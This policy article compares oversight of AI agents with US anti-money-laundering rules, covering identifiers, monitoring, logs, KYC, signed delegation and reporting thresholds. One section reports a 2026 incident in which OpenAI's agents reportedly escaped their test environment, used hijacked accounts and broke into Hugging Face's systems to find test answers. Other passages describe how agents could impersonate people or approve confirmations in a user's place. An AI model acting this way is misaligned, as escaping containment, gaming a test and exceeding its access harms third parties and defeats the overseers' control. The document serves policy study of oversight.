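# Monitoring AI agents at scale without mass surveillance: lessons from anti-money-laundering rules and privacy-preserving proofs

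## What agent monitoring and bank monitoring have in common

Agent monitoring is the practice of identifying AI agents, watching what they do and keeping records of it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little supervision. Researchers and lawyers have proposed several ways to make this activity visible to the companies that run agents, the businesses that agents deal with and, in some versions, governments. Banks already do something comparable. Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a US law of 1970 that Congress has amended several times, American banks identify their customers, watch transactions and report suspicions to the government. Most countries now have similar anti-money-laundering (AML) rules.

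### What agents do, and why people want to see it

A chatbot only produces text, so someone planning a holiday can ask it for an itinerary but still has to book the flights. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses holiday planning to illustrate the difference between tools and actors. Given the goal, an agent splits it into smaller tasks, weighs destinations against the traveller's budget, books flights and rooms, and arranges the visa. The chatbot and the agent may use the same language model, but the agent has extra software around the model, called scaffolding. This includes a routine for planning, a memory that outlasts one exchange, and connections to outside services through which the model can search, run programs or pay.

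*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. On this view, a system has more agency the more it acts in the world on long-term goals without a human intervening or specifying the method. A person's session with an online service starts at login and ends at logout, but *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent's task can run unattended for hours or days and pass through several services and organisations without anyone checking identity again.

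People want to monitor agents for largely unrelated reasons. The most obvious is misuse. A fraudster or a would-be weapon maker used to need skilled helpers or years of training, and a capable enough agent removes that obstacle. When harm follows, the police need a way to trace the act to the person behind it. Another reason is malfunction, where the user may have meant no harm. An agent that has a design flaw or has been hijacked by an attacker can take many consequential steps before any human notices, and a user who delegated the task for lack of expertise is badly placed to spot the mistake.

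Other harms show up only across many cases. Chan and colleagues gave the example of an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, hires some of them and then assesses their performance. A bias in such an agent could be invisible in any one decision but serious across all the companies that use it. Agents also act on one another. Automated trading programs reinforced each other's moves in the stock market's flash crash of 2010, and agents that set prices might end up colluding. An agent can start other agents to do parts of its job, so anyone who wants to stop it has to find those as well. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, a common protocol for agents to pass tasks to one another, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

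These reasons require different information. Tracing a fraudster requires a name, but finding a biased hiring agent requires statistics over many decisions, and those statistics need not identify anyone.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues used "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. They examined three measures for getting this information, each of which can be light or intrusive.

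An agent identifier is a label showing that an agent is acting and, in some versions, which agent it is and who is responsible for it. For example, it could be a line in the header of a request that an agent sends to an airline's booking system. A designer has to decide whether to label everything an agent produces or only important actions such as purchases, who can see the label, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent is involved. The label may need cryptographic protection to identify one agent reliably, such as a signature that verifies where the agent comes from. A fuller version links the label to an "agent card", a file that might list the agent's goals, its permissions, its safety test results and the people behind it. Identifiers could help organisations tell which activity comes from agents. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a survey by the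 Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from agent activity.

Real-time monitoring means that software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. It suits clear rules, such as bans on certain actions or on leaking sensitive data, and caps on usage. It can also follow several agents at once and look for patterns such as prices that move together. After a flag, the provider (the company that runs the agent and serves it to users) might pause the agent until the user confirms the action. None of this requires an archive. Chan and colleagues compared it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without anyone keeping the chat history. Some cloud companies already offered business customers language models with no logging, on condition that the abuse monitoring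 stayed on, although "no logging" could still mean keeping logs briefly (for 72 hours, in Google's case).

An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. Investigators can use it afterwards to trace an accident to its cause, and researchers can use it to look for problems that no filter was built to catch. Harms that take years to emerge may require keeping logs after the agent is no longer in use. Logs can range from a brief summary to a record of every step, and recent proposals favour detail. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI inside companies, lists as minimum evidence the agent's identity, the steps of its plan, its tool calls with their inputs and outputs, approvals, results, errors and repairs. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) would also record the agent's objectives and every human intervention. *Risks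 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes both logs and lasting identifiers for each agent as foundational controls. Such frameworks now treat as basic the measures that Chan and colleagues offered in 2024 as options that needed more study.

Those frameworks deal mainly with records that organisations keep for their own use. A regime modelled on banking rules adds a duty to report to the state.

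### One cash deposit, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant deposits $6,000 in cash into her account in the morning and another $5,500 at a different branch in the afternoon. When she opened the account, the bank ran know-your-customer (KYC) checks, verifying her identity and judging how much risk she posed. When the bank has to report a cash transaction, it must also verify the identity of the person at the counter and record the details of their identity document, such as a driving licence number. A note reading "known customer" is not enough, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use.

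The bank records both deposits. Neither is above $10,000, but the bank must add up a person's cash deposits across all its branches over one business day if it knows they belong together. It must then treat the two deposits as a single transaction of $11,500. For that amount, the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) within 15 days, even if nobody suspects anything. The report goes to FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives and stores AML reports.

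Separately, the bank's monitoring software looks for unusual activity. It might apply a fixed rule, such as flagging cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, or it might compare the restaurant with its own past and with similar businesses. If the owner normally deposits $2,000 a day, a much larger deposit may raise an alert. An employee then checks her file for an explanation, and there may well be a good one. FFIEC mentions inheritances, gifts and property sales among the legitimate events that can set off an alert.

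If the employee finds no explanation, the case goes to a person or committee with the authority to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report that a firm must file when it suspects crime. FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank does not have to prove that a crime took place. It normally has 30 days to file, counted from when its review gives it reason to suspect a crime, not from the alert. It must not tell the owner about the report. However, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), regulators reminded banks in September 2026 that they may discuss the underlying transactions with customers.

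The SAR joins the CTR in FinCEN's database. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, the database took in 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs that year, and 464 federal, state and local agencies could search it. An investigator who searches for the restaurant owner's name, perhaps for another case, can find both reports and is responsible for working out whether she broke the law.

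Every step has a counterpart for agents, though several of the counterparts are proposals.

| Step | Cash deposit | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | KYC checks on the customer | Agent identifier that leads to a user and a provider |
| Transaction record | Account entry with date and sum | Activity log |
| Automatic report | CTR above $10,000 a day | Notice to an authority when an agent crosses a fixed line, for instance in spending or computing power |
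| Alert | Software picks out an unusual deposit | Real-time monitor flags an action |
| Human review | Bank employee checks the customer's file | Provider's employee examines what the agent did |
| SAR | Bank reports a suspicion in confidence | Provider reports suspected misuse |
| Government database | FinCEN's store of reports | Central store of reports from many providers |
| Investigator | Agency searches for a name | Regulator follows the identifier to the people responsible |

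Providers can build identifiers, monitors and logs by themselves, but a duty to report needs a law. *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, by the legal commentator de Mello Barreto (March 2025), applied the BSA model to AI misuse and noted that American providers had legal ways to share information about threats with the authorities but no clear obligation to do so. It argued for a central collection point because a user whom one provider bans can move to another.

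Deadlines of 15 and 30 days suit a system that produces leads for investigators, but they fit agent monitoring badly. Kolt doubted that traditional monitoring would cope with agents working at superhuman speed and scale, and a review that begins days after an alert would come too late to stop most of what an agent can do in an afternoon. A real-time monitor can step in sooner, but it catches only what software can recognise immediately.

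### Where the comparison bends

The restaurant owner's two deposits became one reportable sum because dollars can be added together. Regulators also set all their thresholds in dollars. Banks keep records of funds transfers from $3,000, report suspicious transactions from $5,000 and report cash above $10,000. Regulators can tighten or loosen these rules by changing the amounts. The Treasury was considering higher thresholds in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). In the same month, FinCEN renewed an order that sets a lower threshold for money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico, which must report cash transactions from $1,000.

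Agent activity has no such unit. Chan and colleagues suggested that a monitor might flag payments above a certain amount, heavy use of computing power, a large number of sub-agents, or control of many physical systems at once. These four measures can't be converted into one another. An agent could register low on all of them and still delete a hospital's backups. An agent that reads millions of web pages for a linguist would use a lot of computing power without harming anyone.

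The lack of a unit comparable to money mostly affects automatic reports, because judging suspicion never depended on units, even in banking. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) observes that there is often no stable definition of suspicious behaviour in advance, and that a payment that looks ordinary alone can look suspicious beside others. Banks and agent providers therefore both have to work out what counts as suspicious, but agent providers also have to find a unit to measure before they can set their own version of the $10,000 threshold.

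An agent's log can also reveal more than a bank record. The bank's record of the deposit contains a sum, a date, an account and a name. Payment records can be revealing, for example when they show that someone paid a clinic or a divorce lawyer. But an agent's log can contain the question about the symptoms and the letter to the lawyer, along with a draft novel or an employer's source code. De Mello Barreto writes that interactions with AI can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships, and suggests that American courts may therefore want stronger safeguards than those they accepted for bank records in 1974. Chan and colleagues add that as agents take over more of what people do, information about the agents comes close to being information about their users. An agent with access to someone's files may also copy other people's details into its log.

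Some measures threaten privacy much more than others. A label on an agent's purchase need not give an airline much more information than a card payment would. A monitor can check everything an agent does without storing any of it, whereas a detailed log keeps a full record for anyone who reads it later.

### A working definition of mass surveillance

Mass surveillance can be defined, for both banks and agents, as routinely collecting or searching identifiable records of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Monitoring systems can vary separately in whom they cover, how identifiable their data are, and who can search the data.

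Banks file SARs on people they suspect and CTRs on anyone who handles enough cash, and they also run monitoring software over ordinary customers' accounts. Agent monitoring could cover a very large number of people at a single point, because a handful of companies dominate the market for rented computing power. Chan and colleagues warned that monitoring those companies' users would amount to monitoring much of society.

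Records with names attached identify people most directly, records with the names removed less so, and summary statistics least. Removing names probably protects privacy less in an agent's log than in a list of payments, because people's messages tend to reveal who they are. Some cryptographic methods avoid handing over the record at all. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

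Searches might be limited to the provider, allowed for an agency that requests one specified record and gives a compelling reason, or open to hundreds of agencies at will. De Mello Barreto's suggested safeguards mostly limit searching. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, the law could forbid bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, and providers would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Coverage would stay broad, but officials would have far less to search.

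CTRs meet the definition. The bank filed the CTR naming the restaurant owner before anyone suspected her of anything, and users across government ran more than 63.9 million searches of BSA data in fiscal year 2025. On a strict reading, the bank's own monitoring software also meets it, because it routinely searches the named accounts of unsuspected customers, though the results stay inside the bank until it files a report or an agency asks for records. A monitor that checks every agent but keeps no log covers just as many people and leaves nothing to search afterwards. A provider could cover everyone without identifying anyone to outsiders by releasing only counts of what agents do, but a person or program would still have to read the underlying activity to produce those counts.

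## Who can watch an agent, and who answers for it

Suppose the restaurant owner from the cash-deposit example hands her weekly ordering to an AI agent. The agent runs on a model provider's servers or on rented machines, visits a wholesaler's website, fills a basket and pays by card. The model provider, cloud host, wholesaler and payment network each handle part of the order, so each could monitor that part. They differ in how much data they would have to collect and in whether their records can be traced to a person.

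### One order seen from four places

The model provider can usually see the most. Whoever runs an agent can see its inputs and outputs by default, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the provider could read the owner's instruction, the agent's plan and each request to the wholesaler. To have a record of the order, it would only need to keep what already passes through its servers. The provider sees less if the owner rents only the model and runs the scaffolding herself. It then sees the text that goes into and out of the model, and learns what happened at the wholesaler only if her software passes the result back. If someone builds an agent from several companies' models, each provider may see too little to become concerned. Even a complete log doesn't identify the person behind an anonymous account, so the provider would also have to check its users' identities.

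If the owner runs the agent on a server rented from a cloud host, the host knows who pays the bill and how much computing time the account uses, but it doesn't normally know what the program is doing. Chan and colleagues suggested that hosts could look for very large deployments of agents and ask the customers running them to prove that they have identifiers or monitoring in place. One agent ordering flour would never attract attention that way. To see more, the host would have to inspect its customers' programs or traffic, which could reveal sensitive information about them. Attackers might also get that information if the host's security is lax.

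The wholesaler sees everything the agent does on its site and nothing it does elsewhere. If someone orders forty kilos of flour at three in the morning, the wholesaler can't tell whether the owner asked for it or whether the same agent placed the same order with five competitors. Its logs are best for studying what agents do to its own service. To connect an order with a responsible person, it would need either an agent identifier on the request or proof of identity from the customer.

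The payment network and the owner's bank see the card, merchant, amount and time of a purchase, but usually not what was bought. An agent that deletes files or sends threats may never make a payment for them to see. Both have long experience of stopping transactions, and banks already suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. To tell an agent's mistake from a purchase the owner wanted, they would need evidence of what she had allowed. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing note for heads of public services and businesses, describes early payment schemes that combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a record. Loosemore does not know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing.

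Joining these views would let an investigator follow the order from start to finish, but it would also give whoever joined them a detailed picture of the owner's week. How easy they are to join depends on the design of the agent identifier. If the agent shows the same label everywhere, the wholesaler, an airline and a pharmacy could match their records. Chan and colleagues describe a more restrained route. A regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams uses the identifier in the transactions to find the agent's card, then asks the provider to investigate or shut the agent down. With this arrangement, the shops could hold a label that means nothing to them, and only the provider would hold a name.

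### Know your customer, from banks to AI companies

A bank's KYC checks help an investigator find the person at the end of a money trail, and they also tell the bank what is normal for that customer. When the restaurant owner opened her account, the bank had to collect and verify her name, date of birth, address and an identification number. If the restaurant is a company, US rules also made the bank ask who ultimately owned or controlled it, which meant anyone with a quarter or more of the shares, plus one person who runs the business. The bank then asked what the account was for and what deposits to expect. Her answers help the bank notice an unusually large deposit later.

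Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed such checks for cloud companies. Their immediate concern was a gap in American export controls. The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud providers had no duty to verify their customers. Under the scheme, providers would verify customers who used more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, look for fraud and report any customer who matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. The government could also make providers refuse service. Egan and Heim preferred this to the blanket ban on cloud access proposed in a July 2023 bill in Congress. They argued that cloud providers can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas exported chips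 can't be recalled.

They also argued that the scheme did not require sacrificing privacy, because cloud providers already measure each customer's chip time for billing. That is convincing for the amount of computing, but less so for reports to the government or for identity documents, which many providers would be collecting for the first time.

A bigger limitation for agents is that Egan and Heim designed the scheme around training the most advanced models and set aside running models afterwards. An agent that defrauds pensioners needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that training takes. Egan and Heim did consider one case in which the customer is an agent, a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing power. They wanted providers to check that every customer was a legitimate legal entity. That should stop a model from opening an account in its own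 name, but not from using somebody else's.

The US Department of Commerce took up part of the idea in January 2024. It proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021.

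Model providers have their own reason to know their customers, because the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse the traces of a break-in by AI agents. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models.

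OpenAI's programme for this problem, Trusted Access for Cyber, takes applications from security teams that want to use its models for defence. OpenAI (2026) says it added Hugging Face after the break-in. The programme resembles the risk-based approach in banking, where the depth of a check depends on the estimated risk. A company that wants to work with attack code has to apply, while someone who wants a recipe does not. The programme is much narrower than bank KYC, which covers every account holder, and it would not identify someone who commits an ordinary-looking fraud from an ordinary account.

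### A signed delegation, step by step

The wholesaler needs to know whether the restaurant owner allowed this particular order, and a provider can't tell it that just from knowing who she is. Proposals for checking this are called "know your agent". In Loosemore's version, a service checks who runs the agent, whose authority it acts under and what that person allowed, then keeps a record that the person can use to challenge the result.

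Here is how that could work for one order:

1. **Permission.** The owner allows her agent to buy kitchen supplies from this wholesaler, for at most $800 in total, until midnight on Friday. A small file records those limits.
2. **Signature.** On Wednesday the agent prepares an order for $640. The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, attaches the permission and signs the whole request. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if a single character of the message has changed.
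3. **Who sent it.** The wholesaler checks the signature. If there is none, or it doesn't match, the wholesaler refuses the order.
4. **What she allowed.** The wholesaler compares the order with the permission. Kitchen supplies are in scope, $640 is below the cap and Friday has not passed. It also checks that the owner hasn't cancelled the permission in the meantime.
5. **The wholesaler's own limits.** The shop may have rules of its own, such as a maximum order or a fresh "are you sure?" to the owner before anything unusual or irreversible. A new delivery address might be a reason to ask.
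6. **Receipt.** If everything passes, the wholesaler accepts the order and sends the owner a receipt, so that she can see what the agent did in her name and dispute it. If a check fails, it refuses and gives the reason.

How much protection this gives depends partly on who signs the permission. If only the operator signs, the wholesaler has to trust the operator's claim that the owner agreed. If the owner's phone or login service also signs, the wholesaler can check her consent for itself.

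The wholesaler can read the expiry date in the permission, but it has to ask someone whether the permission has been revoked, and whoever answers learns where the agent is shopping. Permissions that last only a few hours reduce the need to ask.

The cap raises a problem that banks know from cash deposits. If the agent orders another $200 of supplies on Thursday, bringing the total to $840, the wholesaler should refuse, and it can because it took both orders. But if the owner had allowed $800 across any wholesalers in town, each would see only its own orders, and somebody would have to add them all up. A payment card with an $800 limit solves this because the card issuer keeps the total, so the shops don't have to share their records. This is probably one reason why signed delegation has got further in payments than in services where nothing can be added up.

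A valid permission doesn't guarantee a sensible order. An attacker who takes control of the agent could still spend $800 on the wrong goods. Loosemore answers that a well-behaved agent would stay within its permission anyway, and that the checks are there to limit the damage from a hijacked one. The owner can then see from the receipt that something has gone wrong.

The wholesaler can do all this while learning fairly little about her. It needs to know that a real customer granted a permission that covers the order, but not her date of birth or what else the agent does for her. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle confirm this without revealing who she is.

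### Agents that carry no evidence

Signed delegation depends on operators being willing to take part. In August 2026, Loosemore asked organisations to prepare for two possible futures, one in which agents declare themselves and another in which many agents are practically indistinguishable from people. Agents that bought things on their own were still marginal then. Visits to American shops through links from AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most of those visitors were people using AI for research.

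An agent that works inside the owner's own browser or phone may be invisible to the wholesaler. The site receives the same account name, cookies and device signals as it would if she were clicking herself. Software that looks for automated behaviour may sometimes flag a likely agent, but it can't establish whether she authorised it. Loosemore therefore recommends treating a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

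Limits on the action itself still work in this situation. A spending cap, a request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the order protect the owner whether she, her agent or a thief placed it. They also preserve privacy, because the wholesaler can apply them to everyone without learning anything new about them. The confirmation is the weak point, because it has to reach the owner through a channel the agent can't use, and an agent with access to her email and phone may be able to approve the order in her place.

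Chains of agents create another problem. Suppose the owner's agent asks a price-comparison agent run by another company, and that agent places the order through an agent run by a third. The wholesaler sees only the third company's signature. To trace the order back to the owner, each company would have to pass on her permission with the same limits or tighter ones, and keep a record of who had asked it to act. A cancellation on Thursday would have to reach all of them. Chan and colleagues proposed that an agent's card should state whether a user or another agent had started it. They also warned that nobody had a way to determine when an agent had created a sub-agent, so the card would depend on honest reporting.

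The hardest agents to watch are those built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a private machine, no model provider or cloud host can watch the agent, so a malicious user might choose this setup to avoid detection. But honest people have reasons to choose it too. After the commercial models blocked its requests, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse the break-in. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. A ban on private agents would have made it harder for the victim to investigate the attack.

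Websites and other services have some leverage over even private agents, which usually need them to get anything done. Chan and colleagues considered letting services refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted provider. An agent could get round this by imitating a person. Honest users would also come under pressure to use a few certified providers, which might keep intrusive logs or offer agents that work badly in the user's language. One remedy would be free, automatic certification for anyone's agent, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites. Services could instead demand identifiers only where the danger is high, such as at laboratories that handle pathogens. Courts or regulators could also leave identifiers voluntary but consider them when deciding how liable people are for agents they run themselves.

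That last option matters because, as Loosemore notes, calling a user the "principal" and software the "agent" doesn't make the software a legal person or decide who pays when something goes wrong. In law, the principal is the person who gives the instruction and the agent is the one who carries it out. A signed permission and a receipt give a court better evidence, but the court still needs a rule for dividing the blame between the user and the companies involved.

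### Shell companies and the abandoned ownership register

Banks have long dealt with similar gaps. Criminals use shell companies, which have no real business of their own, to hold accounts without appearing as the customer. The bank can verify the company's papers and still not know whose money it is handling. A chain of companies that own one another resembles a chain of sub-agents. An agent using someone's ordinary login is more like a front person, because the identity on file is genuine but someone else is acting. Unlike a shell company, though, an agent on a private machine doesn't have to register anywhere.

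The US tried to close the gap with a register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, starting in 2024. BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations* reports that court challenges disrupted enforcement, FinCEN suspended the requirements, and an interim rule in March 2025 effectively ended them for American companies. On 11 August 2026 the Treasury announced a final rule that made the exemption permanent.

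The Treasury said it made the change because reporting burdened businesses. In the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said the change would not compromise national security. The Treasury based its legal authority on a provision of the act that lets the secretary exempt entities under specified circumstances, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported.

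Some foreign companies registered to do business in the US must still report, but they don't have to name American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. A foreigner can avoid the rule by forming an American company instead, because American companies don't have to report.

Banks lost a database that they had hoped would help with their own checks (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). The register would have let a bank check a customer's account of who owns the company. Without it, the bank relies more on what the customer chooses to disclose. In September 2026, FinCEN was preparing a separate rule on how far banks must go to identify their clients' owners (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*).

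A proposal for a national register of agents and their owners would likely face the same objection. Almost every entry would describe someone who had done nothing wrong, and those people would bear most of the burden, while a fraudster could lie or stay off the register. Holding named records on so many innocent people would also bring the register close to mass surveillance. The Treasury's argument was about paperwork, not privacy, but deleting the records helps with both. Signed delegation avoids a central register by leaving the evidence with the operator, the shop and the user, though an investigator then has to know whom to ask.

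### Who noticed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and several outside accounts show who knew what at each point.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time | Source |
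|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the internet and exchanged messages without permission | One team at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage, then resumed its tests | OpenAI, though the managers handling the incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages | OpenAI |
| 9–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion | Forlini |
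| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents and, a day later, to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement | Everyone | OpenAI |

Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack, without an agent identifier or a warning from a provider. Its own monitoring software detected the intrusion among routine activity, and the company reconstructed the events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, but it could not tell from the log who was responsible. When it went public and informed law enforcement, it did not know which model had driven the attack, or whether someone had misused a commercial model or downloaded an open-weight one.

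The other measures described so far would also have worked poorly. Agents that break into a system are unlikely to present a signed permission. These agents also used other people's accounts, including, by OpenAI's count, four accounts on four other services, so KYC checks on the account holders would have led investigators to more victims.

OpenAI had the widest view of the four and was in the best position to answer the question, since it could examine the agents' actions and written reasoning. But this access was of little use until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, eleven days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI informed Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents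 broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

There was no outside customer to check, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses for public models, to measure what the agents could do without them. Most proposals modelled on KYC focus on customers, so they would have missed this case. But Chan and colleagues had argued in 2024 that visibility should extend to agents that a company uses only internally, and Egan and Heim had raised the possibility that large technology companies might monitor and keep records of their own use of computing power.

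People outside OpenAI continued to find agent activity after July. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found in September that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and tested Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers found no evidence that this earlier activity had led to a breach. OpenAI answered that its August report had disclosed the May event, but the researchers thought the activity went further than the report described. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI employees realised their agents were responsible only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity.

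Outsiders could see the agents' reasoning only with OpenAI's cooperation. With that cooperation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who reviewed the May findings, wanted AI companies to release more data whenever their agents affect someone else's systems.

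## Thresholds for recording and reporting

A provider that monitors its agents has to decide when to keep a record and when to report to someone outside the company. Banks decide this partly by adding up money and partly by judging risk. They have used both methods for decades, long enough for criminals to learn how to evade them.

### A fixed sum and a judgement

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) left the Treasury to set the threshold at which banks must report cash transactions. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has not adjusted it for inflation since, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Software can apply this threshold without anyone having to judge the customer.

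Congress authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 1992. A SAR is required only if someone finds the activity suspicious and it involves at least $5,000. A single $6,000 deposit is too small for a currency transaction report (CTR), which has a $10,000 threshold, but the bank might still have to file a SAR if the deposit comes from a restaurant that has been closed for a month. The number of SARs depends much less on the dollar threshold than the number of CTRs does. According to an earlier GAO report, FinCEN estimated that doubling both thresholds would have cut CTRs by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%.

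A fixed cash threshold treats every customer alike, and an examiner can easily check whether a bank applied it. It also produces reports on a lot of lawful business and gives criminals an exact amount to stay under. A rule based on suspicion sets no such amount, but banks need more information about people to judge whether they are suspicious than to add up their cash.

### What inflation did to $10,000

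Using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. Because the threshold stayed at $10,000, inflation had lowered it by 86% in real terms.

Banks filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably explains part of the rise, and better software for adding up deposits may have contributed. If the threshold had kept pace with prices, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. Just doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the 2023 reports.

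A bill in Congress, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and the SAR floor to $10,000, and adjust both for inflation every five years. Its sponsor, Barry Loudermilk, complained in a statement from his office that the current threshold covers used-car purchases and small businesses' deposits (*Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a community-bank lobby group that supports it, and reported it to the full House in March.

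Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that higher thresholds might instead depend on how long a bank has known the customer, PYMNTS reported. That would spare the restaurant owner a report if she has banked at the same branch for twenty years, but it would also make old accounts more valuable to money launderers.

### Who wants the small reports

FinCEN has estimated that a currency transaction report (CTR) takes about eight minutes to file, and GAO used FinCEN's figures to calculate a cost of around $3.40 per report. Several banks and credit unions put the cost higher, at $10 to $81, because managers and compliance staff check the forms by hand. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023, although some agencies also have copies in their own systems. In a letter to FinCEN, the House Financial Services Committee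 (2026) blamed the thresholds for "tens of millions of unused reports".

The same letter put the yearly cost of complying with the BSA at $59 billion, according to Orrick (2026). Even at $81 each, the 20.9 million CTRs filed in 2023 would have cost about $1.7 billion, or less than 3% of that total. This leaves out some indirect costs, such as the cost of the SARs that banks file on customers who try to avoid a CTR. A higher threshold would save tellers and branch managers much paperwork, but most of the expense of AML compliance would remain.

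Investigators want to keep the reports on smaller transactions. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. The most specific evidence comes from IRS-CI, the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority. According to IRS (2026), the currency transaction reports (CTRs) in its investigations had median amounts between $12,000 and $12,543, and nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject with a CTR under $20,000.

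These medians are weak evidence that small CTRs are especially useful, because most CTRs of any kind are for sums between $10,000 and $20,000 and a random sample would also have a median in that range. To test whether they are, IRS-CI would have to compare its subjects' reports with everyone else's. GAO's data weakly suggest the opposite, since agencies opened 3.4% of the stored CTRs above $50,000 in 2023 and 2.2% of those below. The medians do show that a $20,000 threshold would remove more than half of the CTRs that IRS-CI uses. It isn't clear how many cases would fail as a result, because hardly any agencies track whether CTRs lead to convictions. An estimated 90% of agencies said they could have used SARs instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

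Both sides might accept more exemptions. Officials at IRS-CI, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations supported exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants. Banks can already exempt some businesses but seldom do, because they have to document the decision and review it every year. Filing the CTR is often cheaper and safer than proving that it isn't required, especially for large banks.

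### Structuring, and what regulators did about it

Structuring means splitting activity into pieces small enough to stay under a threshold. The Treasury introduced daily totals in 1987 to stop this, but each total covers only one business day. If the restaurant owner splits $18,000 in cash into a $9,000 deposit on Monday and another on Tuesday, the bank doesn't have to file a CTR.

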